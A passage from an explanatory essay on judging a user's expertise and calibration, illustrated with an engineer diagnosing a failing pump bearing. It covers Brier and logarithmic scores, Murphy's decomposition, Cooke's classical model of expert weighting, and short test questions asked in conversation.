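A comparison class is a group of similar past cases. An engineer who writes "of the last ten pumps that shook like this, three had bad bearings" is using one. It is among the most informative cues in the table, but it is still weak. If cue and accuracy both follow bell curves, the chance that the person with more of the cue is the more accurate of two people picked at random is

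½ + arcsin(r) / π

where r is the correlation. For 0.32 this gives 60%, and for 0.20 it gives 56%, when a coin toss would give 50%. Past accuracy predicts future accuracy far better than anything in the table.

Fame is more of a warning sign. In a long-running study of political experts that Atanasov and Himmelstein include, experts who more often advised governments and businesses and gave interviews tended to be more overconfident, with a correlation of 0.33. If such a person claims to be 90% sure, this is a reason to assume a lower probability, but their view is still worth hearing.

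The evidence on confidence is mixed. In DellaVigna and Vivalt's data, more confident people were less accurate, as the table shows. But in DellaVigna and Pope's experiment, students and online workers who expected to get more answers right made smaller errors. Among the academic experts, the link was weaker and not statistically significant. All these figures compare one person with another, while recalibration relies on comparing the same person's different levels of confidence. An engineer could still be right more often when "90% sure" than when "60% sure".

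### Why experts still differ from laypeople

These weak correlations don't show that anyone's opinion on a pump is as good as the engineer's, because most of the studies compare people who already know a lot about the subject or who chose to enter a forecasting tournament. Atanasov and Himmelstein give the example of a tournament that admits only people with an IQ above 140. IQ would probably correlate only weakly with accuracy there, because the entrants' IQs would differ so little.

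A standard formula shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that across the whole population, knowledge of pumps correlates with accurate diagnosis at r. Let u be the spread of that knowledge among professional engineers, divided by its spread in the whole population. If selection for the job depends only on knowledge, and the link between knowledge and accuracy is the same at every level, the correlation among engineers is

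r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If the correlation is 0.7 in the population and engineers vary one-fifth as much in knowledge as everyone else, the correlation among engineers is 0.19. Someone who studied only engineers would find that knowledge barely mattered, even though it is the main reason to ask an engineer.

This explains less of what Burgman and colleagues found, because their groups ranged from relative novices to people with decades of experience. But nearly everyone had some relevant training, and none of the groups was a sample of the public.

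In DellaVigna and Pope's experiment, academic experts were better than online workers at predicting how many points people would score, but no better at ranking the 15 arrangements from least to most effective. The experts' predictions were off by 175 points on average and the online workers' by 272. The online workers mainly erred by guessing too low overall. Individual rankings in both groups correlated with the true order at about 0.4.

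The size of the gap also depends on the problem. *The moderating effects of problem characteristics on experts' and novices' judgments* reports an experiment in which experts working on a moderately ill-structured problem used fewer but more telling pieces of information than novices, and judged more accurately. The researchers expected the advantage to shrink on problems with either very clear structure or almost none. Long-range political forecasts have almost no structure, and Kahneman and Klein recount that highly educated experts did no better at them than untrained newspaper readers. An assistant should give a profession a lot of weight when its members practise on the kind of question being asked, and can then mostly ignore rank and reputation within the profession.

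### Reasons written with AI help

The correlations for written reasons come from research published in 2021 or earlier, when people mostly wrote their own explanations. A user can now ask a chatbot to defend the bearing diagnosis and paste in three balanced paragraphs with a comparison class and several sources.

Chatbot use should make mentioning a comparison class a weaker sign of accuracy. Suppose that 60% of accurate people and 40% of inaccurate people mention one unprompted, a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and that a chatbot includes one 95% of the time for anyone who asks. If half of each group uses the chatbot, the ratio falls to about 1.15, and if everyone does, it falls to 1. These numbers are invented, and the real loss depends on who uses chatbots and how. A careful engineer, for example, might use one only to tidy up reasons they already had. Atanasov and Himmelstein raise a similar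 worry about personality questionnaires, which lose some of their value once people learn which answers make them look good.

Polished writing has never been proof of knowledge. Larrick and Feiler point out that an astrologer can reason consistently and eloquently about the stars without predicting anything. But skilled people often struggle to explain what they do, as the nurses did. An assistant that rewarded well-written reasons would favour a user whose reasons were written by a chatbot over a mechanic who types only "sounds wrong".

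Specific observations should be better evidence of private knowledge. A chatbot can list the typical signs of bearing wear, but someone has to tell it that the noise began on Tuesday or that the last crew left out the grease. Because a chatbot could invent such details, the assistant should ask about them, ideally requesting something the user has to go and look at. It should also consider that the general part of the argument may have come from a model much like itself, in which case it would be counting its own opinion twice if it took its agreement as confirmation.

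### Reading the engineer

The engineer has good access to the pump and can hear it, measure it and read its service log. The field is favourable too, because failing bearings make noise and give off heat for physical reasons, and pumps of the same model tend to fail in the same few ways.

The feedback is harder to judge. An engineer who takes the old bearing out and inspects it finds out whether the diagnosis was right. But if the crew throws old bearings away unexamined and always cleans the strainer while the pump is apart, the shaking stops whether the bearing or the strainer caused it, and the engineer counts the diagnosis as correct. Twenty years of that would produce the same kind of confidence as the typhoid doctor's. So the assistant should ask what the last few bearings looked like when they came out, which matters more than how long the engineer has worked there or what certificates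 they hold.

The assistant can also ask for observations that require little skill. Suppose the engineer reports a rattle, which occurs in 80% of failing bearings but also in 40% of pumps with other faults. That likelihood ratio of 2 raises the assistant's estimate from 0.30 to 0.46. The engineer then points a thermometer at the bearing housing and finds it much hotter than the one on the pump next door. If that happens with 60% of failing bearings and 10% of other faults, the estimate rises to 0.84, or somewhat less if the bearings that rattle are usually also the ones that run hot. None of this relies on the engineer's "90% sure". If the engineer is instead writing from home, hasn't been near the pump, and just thinks this manufacturer makes poor bearings, the estimate should stay close to 0.30.

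## How to score past answers: calibration and discrimination

If the plant logs the engineer's diagnoses and what the crew found inside each pump, the assistant can check the engineer's judgement directly. A score that uses both the stated probability and the outcome is better than a count of correct diagnoses, which ignores how sure the engineer was. If a bearing was failing, a count gives the same credit to someone who put the chance of failure at 51% as to someone who put it at 99%.

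### Two ways to score a probability

The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false. If the engineer says "90%" and the bearing is failing, the score is 0.01. If the bearing is sound, it is 0.81. A person's overall score is the average across all their answers, and lower is better. Always saying "50%" earns 0.25. (Some researchers, including Atanasov and Himmelstein, double these figures.)

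The *logarithmic score*, which the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1952, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the person gave to what happened. An answer of "90%" therefore gets a penalty of 0.11 when the claim is true and 2.30 when it is false.

Both are *proper scoring rules*, which means that people do best, on average, by stating what they believe. For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. If the engineer believes the chance is q and says p, the score they should expect is

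q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The engineer's answer doesn't affect q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is smallest when p equals q. An engineer who believes 70% can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 70%. Saying 90% worsens the expected score to 0.25, the same as saying 50%.

Without the squaring, the rule would reward exaggeration. If the score were just the gap between probability and outcome, the same engineer could expect 0.42 from saying "70%" and a better score, 0.30, from saying "100%". Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, note that a linear score of this kind is improper despite its intuitive appeal.

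A proper score can still encourage exaggeration if the reward for it is badly designed. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes football prediction tournaments in the mathematics department at York. If only the winner gets a prize, people in second or third place near the end have a reason to state more extreme probabilities than they believe and hope to get lucky. An assistant that listened only to users whose scores passed some threshold would give users a similar reason to misstate their confidence.

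The two scores differ most in how they treat confident mistakes.

| Stated probability of a claim that proves false | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite |

One false "100%" gives a person an infinitely bad logarithmic score, whatever else they got right. MacKay defends this for gamblers, because someone who stakes everything on the wrong outcome has nothing left to bet. But people in the early calibration research were wrong about 20% of the time when they were absolutely certain, so most users who type "100%" would soon get an infinitely bad score.

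Gneiting and Raftery explain the difference between the Brier and logarithmic scores in terms of decisions. Suppose a crew replaces a bearing whenever its chance of failure is above some cut-off. The Brier score gives equal weight to mistakes at every cut-off, while the logarithmic score gives them more weight the closer the cut-off is to 0 or 1. The logarithmic score therefore suits problems where one chance in a hundred and one in ten thousand call for different actions, such as whether a boiler might explode. For most of what users tell an assistant, the Brier score is the safer choice. It also splits easily into parts that measure different things.

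### Murphy's decomposition

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into three parts. The first step is to group a person's answers by the probability they stated, so that all the "95%" answers are together, all the "60%" answers are together, and so on. Then

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + outcome uncertainty

where

calibration error = average of (stated probability − share true in the group)²

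discrimination = average of (share true in the group − share true overall)²

outcome uncertainty = share true overall × share false overall

The averages count each group in proportion to its number of answers.

*Calibration error* is zero when every stated probability matches the share of claims that proved true. *Discrimination* is zero when claims the person called likely prove true only as often as claims they called unlikely. It is subtracted because telling true claims from false ones improves the score. *Outcome uncertainty* depends only on the questions and is largest, at 0.25, when half the claims are true.

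The formula follows from the algebra that showed the Brier score to be proper. Within one group, the share that proved true replaces q, so the group's average score is (stated probability − share true)² plus share true × share false. The first term, averaged over the groups, is the calibration error. The second term, averaged the same way, is the variation in outcomes that the person's grouping doesn't explain, which equals outcome uncertainty minus discrimination.

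In *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, Siegert interprets calibration error as how much recalibrating the person's answers improves their score, and discrimination as how much better the recalibrated answers score than stating the overall share every time. Discrimination therefore measures how much a listener could learn from the person after correcting for their overconfidence.

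### Three users

Suppose three users each answer 100 yes-or-no questions, and the true answer is yes for half of them. User A gives yes a 50% chance every time. User B gives yes a 95% chance on half the questions and a 5% chance on the other half, and is right 80% of the time in each half. User C also gives 95% for half the questions and 5% for the other half, but is right only half the time.

| User | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score | Brier score after correction | Logarithmic score |
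| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.1825 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| C | 0.2025 | 0 | 0.4525 | 0.25 | 1.52 |

B's "95%" answers are true 80% of the time, so the calibration error is 0.15², or 0.0225. That 80% is 30 points above the overall share of 50%, so discrimination is 0.3², or 0.09. Subtracting discrimination from the calibration error and adding the outcome uncertainty of 0.25 gives 0.0225 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.1825.

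B and C are both overconfident, but B knows something and C knows nothing. A is perfectly calibrated, but A's answers show no knowledge. A test of calibration alone would rank A first, although B is the only one worth asking. Discrimination measures knowledge, and calibration error measures overconfidence. An assistant that reads B's "95%" as 80% and B's "5%" as 20% scores 0.16, which is better than B's own score. Correcting C's answers in the same way makes them the same as A's.

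The logarithmic score puts B only slightly ahead of A. If B said "99%" and "1%" and was still right 80% of the time, B's knowledge would be the same, but B's logarithmic score would be 0.93, worse than A's. B's Brier score would be 0.196, still better than A's. An assistant that ranked users by their total logarithmic score could therefore rank an informed user too low because they overstate their confidence.

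From B's record we can also calculate the coefficient κ, which measures how far to trust a person's stated confidence. Because the starting odds are even, κ is the log odds of 80% divided by the log odds of 95%, or 0.47.

Real people can look much like B. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. Half of the images did. In the first phase, the novices were right a little under 70% of the time, so they could tell some of the cells apart. Their calibration error was about 0.065 and their discrimination was between 0.047 and 0.059, depending on the group. On those averages, they would have scored about as well by answering "50%" every time. Their κ was about 0.28, so a listener should have read their "90%" as roughly 65%.

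The novices then practised while seeing predictions from an AI that was right about 94% of the time. One group saw probabilities that were too cautious for a model that accurate, and its calibration error later fell from 0.063 to 0.041. Calibration error hardly changed in the groups that saw more confident probabilities or plain verdicts. But the first group had mostly learned to sound less sure about everything, and it showed no clear advantage in discrimination over the others. A user who picks up an assistant's cautious tone could likewise become better calibrated without knowing any more about pumps.

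### What each part can miss

Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, argue that tests of expertise should use the Brier score rather than calibration alone. A method can lower calibration error while making predictions worse. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, re-examined a correction method for image classifiers that an earlier study had rated best for having the lowest calibration error. On a set of images with 100 categories, the method cut average calibration error by more than 90%. But the share of images the models classified correctly fell from 77.5% to 48.3%, and the Brier score, where lower is better, more than doubled.

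Calibration error doesn't show which way a person errs, because it squares the gap. A user who says "65%" and is right 80% of the time has the same calibration error as B, but is underconfident. The assistant also has to check whether the stated probabilities are too extreme or not extreme enough. Discrimination doesn't show direction either. Someone whose "95%" claims are always false and whose "5%" claims are always true gets the highest possible discrimination, and a listener who knows this can reverse their answers.

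A discrimination score also reduces everything a person can tell apart to one number. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* gives an example that also applies to pumps.

Suppose user D is certain and right about a third of the pumps, half of which are failing, and says "50%" about the rest. User E says either "79%" or "21%" about every pump and is perfectly calibrated. Both have a discrimination of about 0.083. If a repair is worth doing whenever the chance of failure is above 25%, D is more useful, because D can sometimes rule the fault out. If it is worth doing only above 50%, E is more useful, because E's answer always favors either repairing the pump or leaving it alone.

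B's corrected score of 0.16 also relies on hindsight, since it uses the results of all 100 questions to correct each answer. In practice the assistant has only the results so far. Foster and Hart prove that if a listener replaces each stated probability with the share of the person's earlier answers at that probability that were true, the score improves in the long run by at least the person's calibration error, whatever the order of events.

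### Allowing for harder questions

Scores are directly comparable only when people have answered the same questions. Suppose bearings cause one in ten pump failures at another plant. An engineer there who always says "10%" scores 0.09, about half of B's 0.1825, without knowing anything about any particular pump.

A *skill score* partly corrects for this by measuring how much of the outcome uncertainty a person removes:

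skill score = 1 − Brier score / outcome uncertainty

B gets 0.27, and the engineer who always says "10%" gets 0. But Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper, meaning that people can expect a better score by misstating their beliefs, although the gain becomes negligible over many answers. Skill scores also adjust only for how often claims are true. Two sets of claims can differ greatly in difficulty even if half the claims in each are true, and MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from different sets of events.

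When many people answer the same questions, researchers can use the other people's scores to measure difficulty. One method is to *standardise* each person's score on a question by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the group's scores vary. If an engineer scores 0.20 on a question where colleagues average 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.10, the standardised score is −1, which is better than average because lower scores are better. Averaging the standardised scores across questions keeps people from looking worse just because they answered harder questions.

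*Item response models*, which come from exam testing, estimate each person's skill together with the properties of each question, including how well it separates skilled people from unskilled ones. As Atanasov and Himmelstein explain, a very easy maths problem does little to distinguish moderate from high ability, since people at both levels will solve it. It can still separate two people of low ability. The model gives more weight to the questions that are informative about the person being assessed.

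An assistant talking to one engineer rarely has colleagues' answers to the same questions. It could compare the engineer's score with what its own estimates would have scored on the same pumps. Siegert recommends choosing a reference forecast that is hard to beat, because a weak one makes the person look more useful than they are. When he scored forecasts of European summer temperatures, their apparent discrimination fell by nearly half if the reference included the previous summer's temperature instead of using only the long-run record.

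People tend to be more overconfident on hard questions, so a correction the assistant learned from the engineer's hardest cases could be too severe for routine ones.

### Grouping the answers

Murphy's formula needs several answers at each stated probability, but a user may say "83%" only once. If every answer has a different probability, each group holds one answer, and its share of true claims is either 0 or 1. Discrimination then reaches its maximum even if the user is guessing.

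The usual solution is to sort the answers into a few *bins*, such as 0–20% and 20–40%. The choice of bins affects the result. People like round numbers, so many answers fall on a boundary such as 80%, and it matters whether they go in the bin above or the bin below. The study of blood cells used five bins, calculated everything both ways and averaged the results.

Even with sensible bins, having few answers makes people look worse calibrated than they are. A perfectly calibrated engineer who says "80%" ten times will often be right seven or nine times instead of eight. This luck alone produces an average squared gap of 0.8 × 0.2 / 10, or 0.016, which is nearly as large as B's real calibration error. Luck inflates discrimination too. Someone who guesses at random on 20 questions and spreads the answers over five bins will score about 0.05 on discrimination on average, about the same as the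 novices achieved with real skill.

Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026) show in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries* that a similar bias affects measures based on the plain gap. In one example, the true gap is 1 percentage point but the estimate averages 2.5. They warn that this bias can make a medical model look less well calibrated for small groups of patients than for large ones. For the same reason, an assistant could judge a new user more overconfident than a long-standing user with identical habits.

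One remedy is to subtract the gap that luck would produce. For a bin with n answers, of which a share f proved true, the corrected squared gap is

(stated probability − f)² − f(1 − f) / (n − 1)

If the engineer said "80%" ten times and was right seven times, the corrected squared gap is 0.010 − 0.023, which is below zero, so the record shows no sign of poor calibration. For each half of B's answers, the same correction only lowers the squared gap from 0.0225 to 0.019.

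Another option is *isotonic regression*, which forms the groups from the data. It assumes only that claims a person rates as more likely should be true at least as often as claims they rate as less likely. Suppose the engineer gave ten answers at each of three levels, and was right on six of the "70%" answers, five of the "80%" answers and nine of the "90%" answers. Because the "70%" and "80%" results are in the wrong order, the method merges them and treats both as 55%. It leaves "90%" unchanged because that result is already in order. In Resin's comparison, this kept nearly all of the classifiers' accuracy, but with a short record the groups can still reflect luck rather than a real pattern.

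### When users say "pretty sure"

Most users express their confidence in phrases like "pretty sure", "probably" or "no way" rather than in numbers, and people mean very different things by such phrases. In 1951, American intelligence analysts reported that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on that wording what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

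Using one table to convert "pretty sure" to 85% for everyone would therefore misstate many people's confidence, and could make some look overconfident when they aren't. If 70% of the engineer's "pretty sure" claims prove true, the engineer is 15 points overconfident according to the table. But if the engineer uses the phrase to mean about 70%, they are well calibrated. We can't tell from the record which is right, because calibration error is undefined until someone decides what number the phrase stands for.

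Discrimination doesn't have this problem. It depends only on how the person sorts the cases, and Foster and Hart point out that relabeling the groups doesn't change the sorting. The assistant can therefore recalibrate phrases just as it does numbers. If the engineer is right 90% of the time when they say "definitely" and 70% of the time when they say "pretty sure", the assistant can use those rates directly.

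This works only if the engineer uses the phrases consistently. "Pretty sure" may mean something different in a quick message than in front of a manager, and a phrase the engineer has used only twice has almost no track record. When a decision depends on the answer, the assistant can ask for a number, and should log both the number and the original phrase to learn how this engineer uses each.

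## Using test questions with known answers

If there is no log of the engineer's past diagnoses, the assistant can create a small record by asking test questions from the engineer's field that it knows the answers to, or soon will. Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed this way of scoring experts in 1988, and it became known as the *classical model*. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, count more than a hundred expert panels that have used it, on subjects such as volcanoes, public health and investment banking.

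### Scoring a range

In a classical-model study, experts answer target questions, which analysts can't settle in any other way, and test questions, whose answers analysts can check. The experts give three numbers for each question. Suppose a test question is how many litres a minute a pump will deliver at next week's flow test, and an engineer answers 180, 210 and 230. The 180 is the engineer's 5th percentile, which means they see a 5% chance that the result will be lower. The 210 is their 50th percentile, or middle estimate, and the 230 is their 95th, so they are 90% sure that the result will be between 180 and 230.

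*Statistical accuracy* scores such ranges with a p-value, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. With ten questions, a calibrated expert should expect one true value to fall outside their 90% ranges.

| True values outside the range, out of ten | Chance of at least this many for a calibrated expert |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.002 |

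An analyst who dismissed everyone with three or more misses would therefore dismiss 7% of perfectly calibrated experts.

The full score also takes into account which side the misses fall on and whether the middle estimates run too high or too low. As Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, explain, the analyst sorts the true values into the four intervals that the three numbers create. In the long run, 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the values should land in them. The analyst then calculates

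D = 2n × the sum over the four intervals of s × ln(s / p)

where n is the number of questions, s is the share of true values that landed in an interval, and p is the share that should have. Statistical accuracy is the probability that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom, the standard yardstick for gaps of this kind, exceeds D. Suppose three of ten true values miss the range and the other seven split four and three around the middle estimates. The score is 0.31 if two misses are too low and one is too high, but 0.06 if all three are on the same side.

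Small differences between good scores mean little. With ten questions, the highest possible score is 0.83, because ten values can't split exactly into the right shares. Hanea and Nane describe two experts with identical 90% ranges, one of whom scores 0.83 and the other 0.39. The lower-scoring expert's middle estimates were exactly right on four questions, and the method counts an exact hit as falling below the middle. Analysts therefore often treat any score above 0.05 as good enough.

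### Information, weights and the cutoff

An expert could get a high statistical accuracy by giving enormous ranges and the occasional deliberate miss, so the classical model also has an *information score*. It measures how far an answer concentrates its probability compared with spreading it evenly over all plausible values:

information = the sum over the four intervals of p × ln(p / r)

where r is the share of the plausible values that an interval covers. If the answer could be anything from 0 to 100, the estimates 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, while 40, 50 and 60 score about 1.15. So do 15, 17 and 75, although that range is three times as wide, because they put nearly half the probability between 15 and 17.

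Multiplying the two scores gives the *combined score*, which determines how much weight each expert gets. Information scores within a panel typically differ by a factor of about three, while statistical accuracy can differ by a factor of thousands or more, so an expert can't make up for poor accuracy with narrow ranges. Experts whose accuracy is below a cutoff get no weight. Analysts usually choose the cutoff that gives the panel's weighted answer the best combined score.

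Most experts do badly on test questions with known answers. Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, in which experts established in their fields answered between seven and seventeen such questions. Only 87 of the 320 experts had a statistical accuracy above 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001. In about a fifth of the panels, nobody scored above 0.05.

An expert with a low score can still have real knowledge. The IT professionals whom McKenzie and colleagues tested knew more than the novices, yet their 90% ranges missed more than half the time. Someone whose ranges miss six of ten answers, with three answers above the range and three below, scores 0.002. The classical model gives such a person little or no weight and relies on the rest of the panel, rather than widening the person's ranges to correct for overconfidence. An assistant usually has only one user to ask,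 so it should recalibrate that user's ranges instead.

### The Great Lakes study

Colson and Cooke illustrate the method with a 2012 study by Rothlisberger and colleagues. The St. Lawrence Seaway lets ships sail from the Atlantic into the Great Lakes, and some bring invasive species. The transport savings are easy to calculate, but nobody can observe what the lakes would be like if the seaway had never opened.

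The researchers asked nine experts, including academics, consultants and government scientists, to estimate the difference. The 41 target questions included how large the fish catch would have been without the invaders. The 13 test questions were about actual figures from 2006, such as the weight of fish landed and the number of days people spent fishing for sport. Nobody knew the answers during the interviews, but government agencies published them later.

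The best expert's statistical accuracy was 0.45, and the worst expert's was less than two in a billion. The worst expert also had the highest information score on the target questions, and the best expert had the lowest, so anyone who trusted the most precise answers would have relied on the worst expert.

Giving all nine experts equal weight produced a combined answer with a statistical accuracy of 0.044. Weighting them by performance raised it to 0.928, the highest score possible with thirteen questions. Only two experts got any weight under this method, about 65% and 35%. The two methods gave similar middle estimates of the damage, but the equal-weight ranges were on average 34% wider.

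With performance weights, the middle estimates of the damage came to $138.3 million a year. For sport fishing alone, the estimate was $106 million, with a 5% chance of more than $800 million. The researchers left out wildlife watching because the experts were too uncertain about it. They extrapolated that preventing further invasions would avoid more than $1.45 billion in losses over fifty years, compared with the $1.41 billion that the seaway would save on transport.

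### Whether performance weights work on new questions

The 0.928 is inflated because the researchers scored the combined answer on the same thirteen questions they used to set the weights. A fairer test would use the target questions, but their true answers seldom become known. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, instead set the weights using 80% of each study's test questions and scored the result on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights had a better combined score than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of a result at least this lopsided would be 0.001.

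The gain varied a lot between studies. In the Great Lakes study, performance weights beat equal weights by only 2% on the held-out questions. In a study labelled San Diego, they scored less than half as well as equal weights.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the test to 49 studies and found that performance weights did better than equal weights in 42. On held-out questions, performance weights had slightly lower statistical accuracy (0.43 against 0.54) but gave considerably more informative ranges. The gain from performance weights was much larger in panels whose best expert had a statistical accuracy above 0.5.

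Critics of performance weights argue that a valid measure of expertise is very hard to build, so unequal weights are unlikely to help much. Equal weights need no test questions, and averaging partly cancels out individual errors. Some early checks supported the critics. Researchers removed one test question at a time, recalculated the weights, and scored the combined answer on the removed question. One analysis found that performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck, and a later one found no significant difference across 40 studies.

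Cooke replies that removing one question at a time biases the result against performance weights. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, the two deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. If an analyst removes one tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert, who now gets four times the weight of the second. The combined forecast then gives tails only a 32% chance, and the analyst scores it on the tail that was removed. The same happens in reverse when the analyst removes a head. This example uses a simpler weighting rule than the classical model, but the same problem affects both. *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, a 2015 reply to two other critics, objects that their evaluation ignored the large public record of how experts had performed.

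Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts were just luck. They shuffled the answers within each panel a thousand times, so that each made-up expert had a random mix of the real experts' answers. If the real experts differed only by luck, a panel's average statistical accuracy should have beaten 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. They estimate that luck could still explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels. The test also doesn't show whether the better experts knew more or just had a better sense of how wide to make their ranges.

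Asking experts for ranges helps even without weighting them by performance. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 raw ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200, but their middle estimates averaged 533. Combining their full ranges gave a middle estimate close to 200, with or without performance weights. Across all the studies, the simple average of middle estimates had 1.46 times the error of the equal-weight combination of ranges and 1.65 times the error of the performance-weight combination. Most of the improvement therefore came from combining ranges rather than from weighting the experts.

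*Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (Rongen, Nane and colleagues, 2025) is the most recent check. It used the same 49 studies and scored the experts in five ways. Four of the measures favoured performance weights, and the researchers found that the fifth misses important biases. They also note that the chi-square calculation is rather inaccurate for the usual number of questions.

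Cooke is an author of all three of these validation papers. *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, 2020) reports a test of the method without him. In it, 58 experts answered thirteen questions by email about future conditions on the Great Barrier Reef, and only 23 scored above 0.05. Performance weights gave a modest improvement, mainly by narrowing the ranges, but the improvement was measured on the same questions used to set the weights. Hemming and colleagues stress that improvement is not guaranteed in other cases.

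There is evidence that established experts differ greatly in how well they judge their own uncertainty, and a few well-chosen questions can reveal some of that difference. For an assistant with one user, this evidence matters more than the choice between weighting methods.

### What makes a good test question

General-knowledge questions, such as Colson and Cooke's example of asking for the population of Venice, make poor tests. Experts do no better than other people on such questions, and their scores don't predict how well they will do in their own field. This makes sense because nothing in an engineer's work teaches them the population of Venice or how far off their guess is likely to be. An engineer may misjudge how far off that guess is and still know to within a few degrees how hot a healthy bearing runs.

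Hanea and Nane rank test questions by how close they are to the target subject and whether they concern the future. The table applies their ranking to the engineer.

| | Prediction | Fact already on record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Same subject** | Best: what will the crew find when it opens another pump on Friday? | Acceptable: how many of last year's pump failures did bearings cause? |
| **Neighbouring subject** | Acceptable: how hot will the new fan motor run? | Last resort: how many fan motors did the plant replace last year? |

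Test questions should require the same kind of reasoning under uncertainty as the target question, not just memory, since someone could memorise a pump manual without being able to diagnose a pump. Hemming and colleagues add that the answers shouldn't be easy to guess, and that at least two people who know the field should check that the questions are fair.

Hanea and Nane also recommend using the same format for test and target questions, because skill at one kind of judgement may not carry over to another. They cite studies in which people who were better at giving ranges tended to be worse at judging how strongly two quantities were related. So the best test of a claim like "90% sure it's the bearing" would be more diagnoses with probabilities attached. But these are yes-or-no questions, which give less information per answer than ranges do, and Hanea and Nane note that scoring them reliably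 takes many more questions. Even for ranges, they recommend at least fifteen test questions in a workshop lasting a day or more.

### Testing a user in conversation

Few users would answer fifteen test questions before getting help with a pump, but many would answer two or three. It is uncertain how well such a short test would work in a chat, because nearly all the panels that Colson and Cooke studied met their analysts in person, and the experts had agreed to take part.

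The assistant can start by asking a question whose answer it can check. If the engineer has uploaded the service log, the assistant can ask what pressure the pump normally delivers and compare the answer with the log. The correct answer should come from a record or a measurement. If the assistant relied on its own opinion, it would mark users wrong whenever they knew better than it did, and those are the users it most needs to identify.

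It can also ask for a specific detail, such as what the last bearing looked like when it came out of this pump. Someone who was there can usually describe it, and the log or a photograph may confirm the description.

A near-term prediction is often better still. Before the engineer measures the temperature of the healthy pump next door, the assistant can ask them for a range they are 90% sure will contain the reading. The healthy pump is a better choice than the faulty one because its temperature doesn't depend on the disputed diagnosis, so the assistant won't confuse evidence about the engineer with evidence about the bearing.

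Suppose the assistant thinks there is an even chance that the engineer can tell failing bearings from sound ones. An engineer with this skill would write "90% sure" for 90% of failing bearings and 10% of sound ones, while one without it would write it for half of each kind. Before any test, the message raises the assistant's estimate that the bearing is failing from 0.30 to 0.50. The assistant then asks two separate questions that skilled engineers get right 80% of the time and unskilled ones 30% of the time.

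| Test result | Chance of skill, judging by the test | Estimate that the bearing is failing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No test | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both right | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| One right, one wrong | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Both wrong | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| Both right, but half of all users look answers up | 0.60 | 0.55 |

These rates are invented, and a test this short proves little about any real person. But even when the engineer gets both questions right, the estimate stays well below the 0.79 the assistant would reach by taking "90% sure" at face value.

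The last row assumes that half of the skilled engineers and half of the unskilled ones look up the answers and always find the right ones. Correct answers are then weaker evidence of skill. Wrong answers count as much as before, because they come only from people who didn't look anything up, so two wrong answers would still put the estimate at 0.33. A user who reads the normal pressure off a manual has given the assistant a useful fact, but hasn't shown that they can recognise a failing bearing by ear.

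Hemming and colleagues warn that experts who answer test questions remotely may find the data behind them, and report that this has happened. Hanea and Nane recommend going through the test questions with remote experts on a video call when the answers already exist. An assistant in a text chat can't watch the user, so it should prefer to ask for predictions and local details that no website contains.

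Good test questions also take time to find. Cooke and colleagues say that analysts need to study the subject deeply, preferably with a specialist on the team. Hemming and colleagues struggled to find questions about the Great Barrier Reef that monitoring data would answer within three to six months, even though the reef is closely monitored. An assistant can write a question about a pump in seconds, but the engineer needs time to answer it, perhaps while the pump is still running on a failing bearing. If there is a real risk that the bearing will seize, the assistant should first suggest stopping the pump.

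The engineer may also resent being tested. The experts on a panel know that the analysts will score them, but the engineer came for help with a pump. A resentful engineer might stop mentioning the noises and smells that the assistant can't observe. The assistant should choose questions that also help with the repair, and explain why it is asking them. For example, measuring the healthy pump gives the engineer a normal temperature to compare with the faulty pump's, so the assistant can ask for a guess beforehand without wasting the engineer's time.

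## How much a short track record can show

Suppose the plant's log contains ten earlier cases in which the engineer said "90% sure it's the bearing", and the crew found a failing bearing in eight of them. The exact 95% confidence interval for the engineer's true accuracy runs from 44% to 97%, so ten cases are too few to rule out that the engineer is right less than half the time. Someone with an accuracy of 44% would get eight or more right only 2.5% of the time, and someone with an accuracy of 97% would get eight or fewer right about as rarely.

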